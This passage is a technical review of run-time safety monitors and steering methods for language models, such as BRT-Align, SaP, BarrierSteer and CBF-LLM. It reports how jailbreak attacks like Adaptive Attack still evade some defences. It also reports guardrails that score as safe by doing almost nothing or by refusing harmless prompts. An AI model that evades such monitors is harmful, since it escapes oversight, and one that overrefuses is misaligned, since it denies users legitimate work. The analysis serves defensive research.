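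Zhao and colleagues also reversed the predictions for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. So if a test counts inaction as safe, an agent that gets almost nothing done can score higher on safety than one whose guardrail works as intended.

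## Can reachability analysis foresee harmful text before it is written?

ReGuard checks an agent's action after the agent has written it out, whereas BRT-Align (BRT stands for backward reachable tube) works token by token while the model is writing. It tries to predict from the model's hidden states that a text will turn offensive while the words so far are still harmless, and then changes the hidden states so that the model writes something else. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents it as the first application of reachability analysis to language models at run time.

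### From a tweet classifier to a value function

The state z is the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20, so one vector has to stand for the whole text. The model uses greedy decoding, which makes the dynamics deterministic:

next z = f(z + u),

where u is a vector that the controller may add to the hidden state. Most of the time u is zero.

An existing classifier, trained on tweets, defines failure. After each token, it estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, so it lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Because the classifier scores the whole text each time, an insult may push the margin below zero and a few polite sentences may bring it back up.

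For training, Karnik and Bansal had each language model answer prompts from BeaverTails, a large collection covering 14 kinds of harm. They recorded the hidden state and the margin at every token. A small network then learned a safety value V from the recursion

V(z) = (1 − γ) · margin(z) + γ · min{ margin(z), V(next z) },

with V equal to the margin at the last token. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the fourth makes the text offensive for a moment. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

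| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The calculation runs from right to left. For the third token, it gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.20) = −0.17. The result already indicates danger at the first token, where the margin is still a comfortable 0.4. A second version of BRT-Align skips the recursion and trains the network to predict the last token's margin. In this example that target is +0.2 at every token, so the network would learn to rate the whole answer as safe.

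Discounting limits how far ahead the recursion can detect harmful text. Suppose the margin stays at 0.4 until the text turns offensive, with a margin of −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the value is negative only for the last three tokens before that point. Karnik and Bansal used γ = 0.99, which extends the warning to 40 tokens in this example.

While the model generates text, BRT-Align compares V with a threshold α. If V is above α, the method changes nothing. Otherwise, it draws random vectors u of length at most R and adds the one with the highest V(z + u) to the hidden state z.

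### Detection and timing

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models on prompts from BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. For Llama2-7b, the recursive version correctly classified 98.5% of the offensive answers and 75.0% of the others.

The second figure matters because most answers are inoffensive. Llama2-7b gave offensive answers to 14.1% of the BeaverTails test prompts. At the reported rates, a monitor applied to 1,000 such answers would flag 139 of the 141 offensive ones and 215 of the 859 others, so about three in five flags would be false alarms. Some of these false alarms may be for answers that were offensive partway through, because the test labels an answer only by the margin at its last token. For example, the test would count a flag on the five-token answer above as a mistake, even though that text became offensive before it ended.

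According to the paper, the warnings come 7 to 10 tokens in advance. But its timing table reports the position of the first flagged token, which averages between 7.4 and 12.3 depending on the model. Calculating the lead also requires the position where the offensive words begin, which the table doesn't give. In one printed example, the monitor gives a warning before the insult to a footballer appears, so at least some warnings are early.

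In theory, the alarm should come even sooner. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire answer. Without discounting, V is the lowest margin in the remaining text, which cannot fall as less text remains. A text that will turn offensive therefore has a negative value from the first token. If the monitor raises the alarm only after ten tokens, the delay comes from discounting, errors in the learned network, or both.

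Later work confirms that much of the information needed to predict harm is available at the start of an answer. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a whole answer will be harmful using only the hidden states after its first token. It picks out and condenses the most informative parts of these states, then classifies the result. It reached F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.83 across five test sets and two models, and scored higher than a simpler detector that used the whole states in nine of the ten comparisons. The task was somewhat easier than in real use, because the data included only answers on which three judge models agreed.

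Treating the model as deterministic assumes that people run it without random sampling. If a program samples tokens at random, the same hidden state can lead to both harmless and offensive text, and V would have to describe a distribution. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a model's greedy answer can be safe while other likely answers are harmful.

### Steering the model away

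To measure steering, Karnik and Bansal took the prompts that had led to offensive answers and counted how many answers were inoffensive after steering. They also ran the method once on all prompts, harmless ones included. The table shows the recursive version:

| Model | Offensive answers that steering made inoffensive | Offensive share of all answers without steering | Offensive share with steering |
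|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Two earlier control-based methods, SaP and RE-Control, did worse on all five models in the first test. But the columns appear inconsistent. If steering repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers and made no others offensive, the offensive share should have fallen from 1.9% to about 0.6%, not 1.7%. For Qwen2-1.5B, it should have fallen to 1.2%, not 3.2%. The first column averages five training runs and the others come from a single run, which may explain part of the gap. Steering probably also made some harmless answers offensive, since the many false alarms created many opportunities for this.

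Steering also made answers fit their prompts less well. Karnik and Bansal measured coherence as the similarity between the embeddings of prompt and answer, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. On the prompts that had led to offensive answers, steering gave lower coherence than SaP for every model, by 0.02 for Falcon-7B and by 0.13 for Ministral-8B. Part of this loss may be harmless, because an inoffensive answer to an offensive prompt should resemble it less, and SaP left most of the offensive answers offensive.

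The printed examples show both good and bad results. In a dialogue about self-harm, the unsteered Qwen2-1.5B generated a reply recommending a method, while the steered model's reply was a question about the patient's reason. Llama2-7b was given the fragment "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" to continue. Its unsteered output described sexual violence against children, while its steered output was a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The steered text is inoffensive but makes no sense, and such text counts as a success in the safety rate.

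### Is a flagged text doomed?

The paper defines the backward reachable tube in the usual way, as the states from which the text becomes harmful whatever the controller does. The matching value function takes the maximum over all ways of steering:

controlled value = max over steering policies of the smallest future margin.

What the network learns is the

uncontrolled value = smallest future margin if nobody steers.

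The recursion has no maximum over actions, and the training texts are unsteered. Karnik and Bansal say they compute the uncontrolled value because they want to know where the model is heading by itself. They also write that a harmful completion is inevitable when the value is zero or less, but this is true only if nobody intervenes.

The two values can be far apart. A car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s from 1,000 m away has a controlled value of +960, because it needs only 40 m to stop. Its uncontrolled value is negative, because it will hit the wall if nobody brakes. BRT-Align likewise flags texts that are on course to become harmful, whether or not steering could still prevent it. Steering turned many flagged texts into inoffensive ones, so those flagged states were never in the tube. By contrast, the value in Cao and Bansal's robot filter includes the maximum over actions.

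The uncontrolled value is still useful for deciding when to intervene. If it is exact, a positive value means the text will stay inoffensive without intervention, and a negative value means it will turn offensive, which is a good reason to act. The value doesn't show whether intervention will succeed or how long the filter could wait. Karnik and Bansal call their filter least restrictive because it leaves harmless texts alone. In the control sense, a least restrictive filter also waits as long as it safely can, so it would not yet brake a car 1,000 m from the wall.

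Computing the controlled value might not help much here, however. Like an agent that can always halt safely, a program can stop the text before the next token, so almost every text that is not yet offensive can still be kept from becoming so. Unlike with a car, foreseeing trouble is then useful because it gives the system time to change course before a user has read half of a sentence that will have to be withdrawn.

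### Large pushes into unknown territory

The choice of u also depends on the uncontrolled value. BRT-Align searches for a nearby hidden state from which the model would write inoffensive text without further intervention. If V were exact, one push to a state with a positive value would be enough.

But the network learned V from hidden states that occur in ordinary text, and the pushes can be larger than those states. For Qwen2-1.5B, the longest hidden state at layer 20 has a length of 80, and the chosen radius R is 100. For Falcon-7B, the figures are 117.5 and 120. A push of that size could cancel the hidden state completely. For Llama2-7b, the radius is only 4% of the maximum length. Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal, but the rule contains no penalty for long pushes. In a space with so many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so if the program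 samples uniformly, almost every candidate has a length close to R.

Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value then favours candidates whose value the network overestimates. Seo and colleagues' simulated car had a similar problem when its world model wrongly predicted an escape from the forbidden area. A network can give a high value to a hidden state that no real text produces, and nobody knows in advance what the model will write from that state. This could explain the snowstorm, although the paper doesn't test it.

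Length is also a poor measure of how strongly a push affects the text. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that two pushes of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. They add their pushes just before the model computes these probabilities and penalise the estimated change in probabilities instead of the length. On 100 prompts, compared with steering without a penalty, this shortened the pushes by 28% and reduced the change in probabilities by 71%, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The answers also scored slightly higher on the quality measure that the steering optimised (9.60 against 9.31).

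### The same classifier sets the target and judges the result

BRT-Align uses the tweet classifier to supply the margins from which the network learns V, to decide which answers count as offensive in the detection test, and to judge whether steering has succeeded. If the classifier misses a kind of offensive text, the network learns to rate that text as safe, steering may push the model towards it, and the evaluation counts the result as an improvement. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a robot filter on a learned failure classifier, but the outcome of their final experiment could be checked without the classifier, by seeing whether sweets lay on the table.

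The classifier seems to miss a lot of harmful text on UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 harmful instructions written to get past a model's safeguards. Even without steering, it rated between 96% and 99.6% of the models' answers as safe. Some of these answers may have been refusals or nonsense, but a polite explanation of how to commit a crime would also pass because it contains no offensive language. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier covers only one form of harm and say that the method should work with others. In their survey, Nosrati and colleagues add that such steering still needs to preserve meaning better and be shown to work in varied high-stakes uses.

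Karnik and Bansal also used test data to choose the steering settings, α and R. They based the choice on the sum of safety, coherence and diversity (a measure of how little a text repeats itself) on the BeaverTails test set, which is included in the reported averages. For Qwen2-1.5B, which has the best safety rate, they chose α = 0.3. The method therefore starts steering when it predicts that the probability of offensive text will reach 20%, well below the 50% that defines failure.

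Using one model as both target and judge is common in this field. Entesari and colleagues do so in their main experiment on answer quality. They say this limits conclusions about quality, and that good scores for coherence and diversity don't rule out answers that exploit the judge. The BRT-Align paper doesn't report any ratings of the steered texts by people or an unrelated classifier. Such ratings would be an obvious check, ideally covering whether the texts make sense as well as whether they are offensive.

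### Forecasting and steering in 2026

A later paper, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), proves results using an uncontrolled value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the unmodified model writes the rest. Its filter draws a batch of possible next tokens from the model and accepts the first one whose value reaches a threshold c. If none does, it takes the one with the highest value. The filter does not change the model's hidden states.

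Suppose a model chooses between three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the chance of a safe answer after each is 90%, 80% and 20%. The answer will be safe 73% of the time. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the third token, which raises the average to 86%. Removing the worst options never lowers the average, and neither does filtering again at later tokens. Einbinder and colleagues use this to prove that the filter never makes an answer less safe in expectation. Their proof assumes that the values are exact and that at least one token always passes, but not that a rejected text would always have led to an unsafe answer.

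They also limit how often the filter disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p, the share of such answers is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

With p = 90% and c = 0.2, this is 2.8%. The bound does not hold when a network estimates the values, so in practice the threshold is set using held-out safe answers. In one test, the share of harmless answers rose from 76% to 93.5% on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. But here too, one language model both labelled the training data and judged the results.

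*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) comes closer to the controlled question by using hidden states from the first few tokens to predict whether a given steering intervention will work. The predictor was trained on 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts and reached a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over the possible outcomes) of about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen. A filter could use this prediction to choose between steering a text and stopping it. However, each prediction covers only one intervention, whereas the controlled value depends on the best of all possible interventions.

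In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) forecast harm without control theory. They have four language models each continue every unfinished answer four times, then train a monitor to predict the average harmfulness of the 16 continuations. They reject labeling every part of a harmful answer as harmful, because that would teach a monitor that openings such as "I" or "The" are dangerous.

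They also tested the timing of alarms on 813 harmful answers in which the first unsafe passage was marked. Their largest monitor raised the alarm before the end of that passage in 92.6% of the answers and missed 4.9% altogether. An alarm near the end of the passage still counts as on time, so these figures don't show how many tokens of warning a user would get.

*AERIC* (2026) trains a monitor on hidden states to predict when harm will begin within a set number of tokens. Its alarms prevented an average of 24 to 42 tokens from appearing, depending on the model and test set. This figure counts every token up to the end of the answer, including any harmless ones before the harm would have begun, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of the first harmful word the alarm came. That measurement is also missing for BRT-Align.

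## How are safe sets drawn among a model's hidden states and enforced?

The first method to apply optimal control to hidden states was RE-Control, introduced by Kong, Wang and colleagues in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024). It uses a small network to predict how highly a separate reward model will rate the finished answer, and at each token it changes the hidden state in small steps to raise that prediction. On a set of test dialogues, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-7B's answers to the reference answers 57.6% of the time without RE-Control and 75.6% with it, but too many steps made the answers incoherent and repetitive. In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) also trained the network to rank preferred answers above rejected ones, which improved win rates of this kind by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. RE-Control has no safe set, because it tries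 to raise the predicted rating at every token, however good the answer already is. Later methods draw a boundary among the hidden states and change a state only if it lies on the unsafe side.

### A polytope of safe states

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe states in a polytope, a region with flat walls. Their method, SaP (for Safety Polytope), first converts a hidden state into 16,384 features, most of which should be zero. For each wall k, it then computes

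clearance_k = threshold_k − weights_k · features,

which is positive on the safe side. A state counts as safe if all its clearances are zero or more. "Safe" here means only that a trained classifier labels the state safe, not that some way of acting will avoid harm from then on.

Training adjusts the features, the weights and the thresholds together. With c as the desired safety distance, the penalties are

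- for a safe example, the sum over all walls of max(0, c − clearance_k)
- for an unsafe example, max(0, c + clearance_z), where z is the one wall assigned to that example.

Suppose the required margin c is 5. A safe state with clearances of 7 and 2 gets a penalty of 0 + 3 = 3. An unsafe state should lie at least 5 beyond its assigned wall, so one that lies only 1 beyond gets a penalty of 4. Two further terms keep the weights small and most features at zero. The assigned wall is normally the one the state violates most, but the program reassigns some examples at random so that more walls are used. Many walls still went unused. Some of the others specialised without any category labels, with one responding mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

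The idea of a polytope comes from a theory in which a policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget. Costs are linear in the policy's average features, so any mixture of safe policies is also safe, and the known safe policies span a polytope. This argument doesn't carry over to single hidden states, because a point halfway between two safe hidden states need not be safe. The theory therefore motivates SaP's use of a polytope but doesn't prove that it works.

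To steer the model, SaP searches for the nearest hidden state inside the polytope. It approximates this state by taking 100 gradient steps to minimize the distance moved plus penalties for crossing walls, so the result may still lie outside. The objective can also include a reward for moving further inside. For Qwen2-1.5B, this reward was weighted 500 times as heavily as the penalty, so the optimization no longer targeted the nearest safe state.

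Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine attack methods. They trained it on the three most effective ones, leaving out one called Adaptive Attack, which they used only for testing. Each cell gives the result without and with SaP:

| | Average attack success | Adaptive Attack only | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
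| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The average attack success rate for Qwen2-1.5B comes mostly from Adaptive Attack, which always succeeded. The other eight attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report that SaP can make a model's output incoherent under attack, especially with Ministral-8B. Incoherent output counts as a successful defence as long as it isn't harmful.

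### Copied labels and neural barriers

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace SaP's walls with neural networks and take the steering rule from control barrier functions. They ran nine attack methods on each of four models, using 320 harmful requests for training and 80 others for testing. A classifier labelled each complete answer as safe or unsafe. They gave every token's hidden state at layer 20 the label of its answer, as Chen and colleagues had done. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. For Llama-2-7B, which resisted most attacks, only 3.6% of the states were labelled unsafe.

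The copied label therefore marks "Sure" as unsafe in a harmful answer that begins "Sure, here is". Kavumba and colleagues rejected such labels for their monitor for this reason. But a hidden state also reflects the request, so the network may learn to treat "Sure" as a bad sign only when it follows a request for something like a bomb recipe. The label then works as a forecast, much like the uncontrolled value in BRT-Align, except that it also marks the harmless tokens after the harmful passage.

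Each barrier b_k is a network with five layers that turns a hidden state into one number. By default there are four, with about 24 million parameters in total for Qwen2-1.5B. Training minimises

- for a safe state, the sum over all barriers of max(0, −b_k)
- for an unsafe state, max(0, lowest b_k + ε), where ε is a small safety distance.

A state counts as safe if all four barriers are zero or more. Neither training term refers to how hidden states change from token to token, so this is ordinary classifier training. A valid barrier function for the car, by contrast, had to include the stopping distance. Hu and colleagues' dialogue filter at least had a training term for the next turn.

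### One steering step

BarrierSteer checks each new hidden state h_t before the model writes its next token. If all barriers are zero or more, it changes nothing. Otherwise, it treats the difference between h_t and the previous token's state h_{t−1} as a movement, and solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. It looks for the movement u that is closest to h_t − h_{t−1} and satisfies

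(slope of b at h_t) · u + α · b(h_t) ≥ 0

for every barrier. The corrected state is h_{t−1} + u. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

In one dimension, let b(x) = 1 − x, so that states up to 1 are safe, and let α be 0.01. Suppose the previous state was 0.9 and the model is heading to 1.2. The slope of b is −1 and b(1.2) is −0.2, so the condition becomes −u − 0.002 ≥ 0. The model's own movement is +0.3, and the closest permitted movement is −0.002. The corrected state is 0.9 − 0.002 = 0.898. Other cases turn out less well:

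| Previous state | State the model is heading to | Corrected state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.898 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.494 | No |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 (no change) | No |

In the second case, the required movement is −0.006, which is far too small to get below 1. In the third, the model is already moving towards the safe side faster than the condition requires, so the unsafe state is left unchanged. Tran and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each step multiplies a violation by at most e^−α. At a strength of 0.01, a violation can therefore take 69 tokens to halve and may never reach zero.

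If there is only one barrier, the quadratic program has a closed-form solution, which needs no search:

corrected state = h_t + (shortfall / |g|²) · g,

where g is the slope of the barrier at h_t and the shortfall is the amount by which the model's own movement misses the condition. In the first case the shortfall is 0.302. Of this, 0.300 cancels the model's latest movement and only 0.002 comes from the barrier's value. At low strength, the method therefore mostly undoes the part of the movement that led out of the safe set.

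The formula is also quick to compute. On Qwen2-1.5B, a correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP. Generating a set of answers took 35 seconds without any defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### Dynamics without a stopping distance

In the equations of Tran and colleagues, the next state is the previous state plus u, and u can be anything, so the controller can move the hidden state anywhere. If a driver could move a car this way, the distance to the wall would be a good barrier function, because the car's speed would not carry it forward. Under these dynamics, any smooth classifier with a nonzero slope wherever the barrier-function test applies will pass it, and a controller can keep the state in any set.

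The barrier condition then acts much like a projection, which moves a point to the nearest place where a constraint holds. The closed-form update is a projection onto a flat boundary that BarrierSteer recomputes for each token. SaP moves states toward the learned safe set itself, while BarrierSteer's boundary lies close to the previous state, whether or not that state was safe. BarrierSteer also does nothing until a state has crossed the boundary, so it lacks the gradual braking that distinguishes barrier functions from a simple switch.

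A real language model does not follow these dynamics, in which the next state starts from the previous state as the controller left it. To compute the next token's state at layer 20, the model runs the new token through the first 20 layers, using the keys and values that those layers stored for earlier tokens. A correction made after layer 20 does not change those keys and values, so it can influence the next state at layer 20 only by changing which tokens the model writes.

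Tran and colleagues present the dynamics as a local approximation that they update at every token, and don't claim it describes a whole answer. But the states at two consecutive positions belong to different words, so even a single step may be large. The slope of a curved barrier at h_t may then give little information about the region around h_{t−1}, where the corrected state ends up.

### Merging several barriers

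With many barriers, solving the quadratic program becomes slow. BarrierSteer therefore merges them into one smooth barrier:

B = −(1/κ) · ln( e^(−κ·b_1) + e^(−κ·b_2) + … )

B is never higher than the lowest individual barrier, so if B is zero or more, every barrier is too. The number κ determines how closely B follows the lowest barrier. In the main experiments κ was 100, which makes B 0.1 when the barrier values are 0.1 and 0.5.

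Developers can merge in a barrier for a new danger without retraining the others. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged.

However, this experiment used κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, B is at least ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below their average. Unless the barriers average more than 264, B is negative, even for a state that is safe under every barrier. The method then requires a very large movement whenever any one barrier is violated. The theorem still holds, but the merged safe set is much smaller than the region that is safe under all 14 barriers, and it may be empty.

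Tran and colleagues say that a small κ takes more categories into account. The size of the push probably matters as well. With κ = 50, where B follows the lowest barrier closely, 7.6% of answers were harmful, more than with an average single barrier. Solving the quadratic program with all 14 constraints gave 1.8%, so combining barriers seems to help. But these figures measure only how often answers were harmful, not how the pushes affect ordinary answers. That effect is a concern because Gemma-2-9B with four barriers scored 44% on MMLU at κ = 1, which lowers B by only about 1.4, compared with 71% at κ = 100.

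### Attacks with and without knowledge of the defence

The main test used nine attack methods on the 80 requests held back from training. BarrierSteer had seen the methods before, but not the requests. The last two columns show Adaptive Attack, which searches for prompts that work while the steering is switched on and which Tran and colleagues left out of training:

| | Nine attacks: no defence | Nine attacks: SaP | Nine attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive Attack: no defence | Adaptive Attack: BarrierSteer |
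|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all the known attacks on all four models, but, as with BRT-Align, the classifier that judged the results had also labelled the training data. On Ministral-8B, SaP did much worse than in its own paper, and on Llama-2-7B it gave no protection. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to their stricter split between training and evaluation data, since some earlier tests used the same harmful requests in both. They also describe SaP as limited to linear boundaries, which is true among its 16,384 features but not among the hidden states, because the conversion from hidden states to features is nonlinear.

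The results against Adaptive Attack vary much more. Llama-2-7B was almost fully protected, while on Gemma-2-9B the attack success rate fell from 70% to 53%. The 53% is an average over several training runs with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the drop is uncertain.

The choice of strength probably makes the defence look better than it is. The text gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but the detailed results show that only Qwen2-1.5B used this value and the other three models used 0.1. On Gemma-2-9B, a strength of 0.01 gave an attack success rate of 73%, higher than without any defence. Of the seven strengths tested on this model, one gave a rate of 53% and the other six gave rates from 64% to 73%. On Ministral-8B, lowering the strength from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the success rate of the nine known attacks from 0.8% to 8.6% and that of Adaptive Attack from 20% to 61%. Someone who set the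 strength without seeing such results could easily end up with a much weaker defence.

### What stronger steering costs

The effect of α is clearest on Qwen2-1.5B. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics:

| Strength α | Adaptive Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
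| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At steering strengths up to 0.01, the model refuses few additional harmless prompts. At 0.1, it refuses more than twice as many as without steering, and at 1, it refuses three quarters of them and its MMLU score falls by a third. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company could choose a different strength for each use, but on this model no setting combines strong protection against Adaptive Attack with few refusals of harmless prompts.

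In the main results, Qwen2-1.5B's score on the GSM8K mathematics test falls from 24.94% to 12.95%, so the steered model solves about half as many problems. Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer maintains performance on MMLU and GSM8K, which doesn't fit this result. Their description is fair for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, whose scores barely change, and roughly fair for Ministral-8B, which loses less than 2 points on each test.

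Something other than the barriers may be causing this loss. The score is already 13% at the weakest setting, and it also falls to 12–13% with SaP and with two simpler methods that change hidden states along a fixed direction. Another method that edits the same layer keeps the score at 23%, so editing that layer doesn't always do such damage. The cause might be how the four steering programs ran this test. Until somebody finds it, the claim that steering preserves the model's abilities remains doubtful for Qwen2-1.5B.

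### Safe hidden states, harmful text

An early abstract of *BarrierSteer*, listed by the ICLR conference, presented barrier functions on hidden states as a way of "enforcing safety guarantees". In the revised version of May 2026, Tran and colleagues make the guarantees conditional on the barriers capturing what people mean by safety. In an added series of questions and answers, they say that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee. They also say that a corrected state is not certain to lie in the safe set after one step, as the second and third cases in the worked example show.

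They give two reasons for the missing guarantee. First, training data are finite and the number of possible texts is enormous, so no learned barrier can be right about all of them. Second, even if the barriers classify a hidden state as safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text.

The second reason would apply even if every step ended inside the learned safe set. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so 12 more layers process the state after the correction. These layers also use the stored keys and values of the harmful request, which the correction does not change. Like a state pushed by BRT-Align, a corrected state may also be unlike any in the training data, so the barriers may score it wrongly.

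The results on Gemma-2-9B show that the gap matters in practice. At a strength of 1, Adaptive Attack still succeeded 67% of the time, while the nine known attacks never did. This suggests that weak enforcement isn't the main problem on Gemma-2-9B, although a higher strength does help on Qwen2-1.5B. Either the attack found prompts whose hidden states the barriers rated as safe, or the model wrote harmful text even from the corrected states.

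## Which barrier methods come with proofs, and what do the proofs cover?

A proof that a barrier function keeps a system safe has two parts. The first, usually short, shows that the system stays in the safe set as long as the controller satisfies the barrier condition. The second shows that some available control input always satisfies the condition, which requires knowledge of the dynamics, such as a car's stopping distance. For BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues proved only that violations shrink from step to step in a local approximation. Four other methods come with proofs about whole texts or whole passes through the layers. Of these, the method that models real text generation most closely has no proof that a suitable control input exists. The two most detailed analyses of this question apply to a heavily simplified language model.

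### Blocking tokens that lower a score too fast

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, draw an analogy between a vehicle and a language model, with the generated text as the vehicle's path and undesirable text as the obstacle. The state x is the text so far, and the control input is the choice of the next token. A text classifier provides a score h(x), which is zero or positive for desirable texts and negative for all others. A token passes the filter only if

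h(x with the token added) ≥ γ · h(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. (The 2024 paper uses α = 1 − γ instead.) If the present score is zero or more, so is γ · h(x), and the next score can't be negative. The same argument applies to every later token, so the text never leaves the set that the classifier labels desirable. With γ = 0, the filter is a plain blocklist that removes only tokens that would make the score negative. With γ = 1, the score may never fall.

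Suppose the present score is 0.6 and the model is choosing between three tokens. The last three columns show the probabilities after filtering:

| Next token | Probability | Score with this token | γ = 0 (minimum score 0) | γ = 0.5 (minimum 0.3) | γ = 1 (minimum 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 50% | 0.5 | 62.5% | 100% | blocked |
| "but" | 30% | 0.2 | 37.5% | blocked | blocked |
| "sadly" | 20% | −0.1 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

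The filter scales up the probabilities of the tokens it doesn't block so that they add up to 100%. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that this rescaling is the smallest change to the model's probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that never lets a blocked token through. This is the paper's only new theorem, as the safety theorem comes from Ames and colleagues.

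In the last column of the example, no token passes. Both papers define a barrier function as one for which this can't happen, but neither shows that the classifier's score qualifies. The car's distance to the wall doesn't qualify, even with γ = 0. Suppose the filter decides once per second and the car is 35 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s. Under full braking it passes the test twice, but it is then 5 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. It will travel at least 7.5 m in the next second, so no action passes.

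The published algorithm has no instruction for this case. It checks the tokens in the vocabulary from most to least probable until a set number pass, 30 in the experiments. If fewer pass, it continues past the end of the vocabulary. Letting the program end the text would solve this, because a positive score would then stay unchanged, but the 2024 paper dismisses stopping as too strong an intervention.

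With a vocabulary as large as a language model's, complete dead ends are probably rare. A more common problem is that the tokens that pass are unnatural. In the 2025 experiment, the language model Llama 3 8B continued 50 Reddit posts from their first five tokens, and the filter was supposed to keep the text positive in tone. Miyaoka and Inoue chose openings that the classifier rated positive but that led to non-positive text without a filter. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

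| | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The texts had at most 30 new tokens, so at γ = 1 the filter rejected about 350 tokens for each one it accepted. One of these texts ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The paper advises against γ = 1 and calls it equivalent to a blocklist, but under the paper's own formula the blocklist corresponds to γ = 0, as the 2024 paper correctly states. In the 2024 experiment, which used 100 texts from a single opening, the blocklist rejected 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7.

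The one-step test can also reject texts that look undesirable only at first. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore added a version that looks three tokens ahead. It produced only positive texts at all three sample sizes they tried. A competing method, which generates several three-token continuations and keeps the best, produced 30% non-positive texts with two candidates, 2% with four and none with five.

The guarantee applies to the text itself. If the opening has a positive score and some token always passes, the classifier will never rate the text as undesirable at any point. This holds even if the program picks tokens at random, because a blocked token has zero probability. But the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy, and Miyaoka and Inoue note that theirs was trained on complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

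### The shortest push out of a toxic region

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, work on the hidden states of real models. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), has a linear probe at every layer, a simple classifier that estimates how likely a hidden state x is to lead to toxic text:

toxicity probability = 1 / (1 + e^(w · x)),

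where w is a vector learned from labelled comments. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit p, LiSeCo adds

push = ( ln(1/p − 1) − w · x ) / |w|² · w

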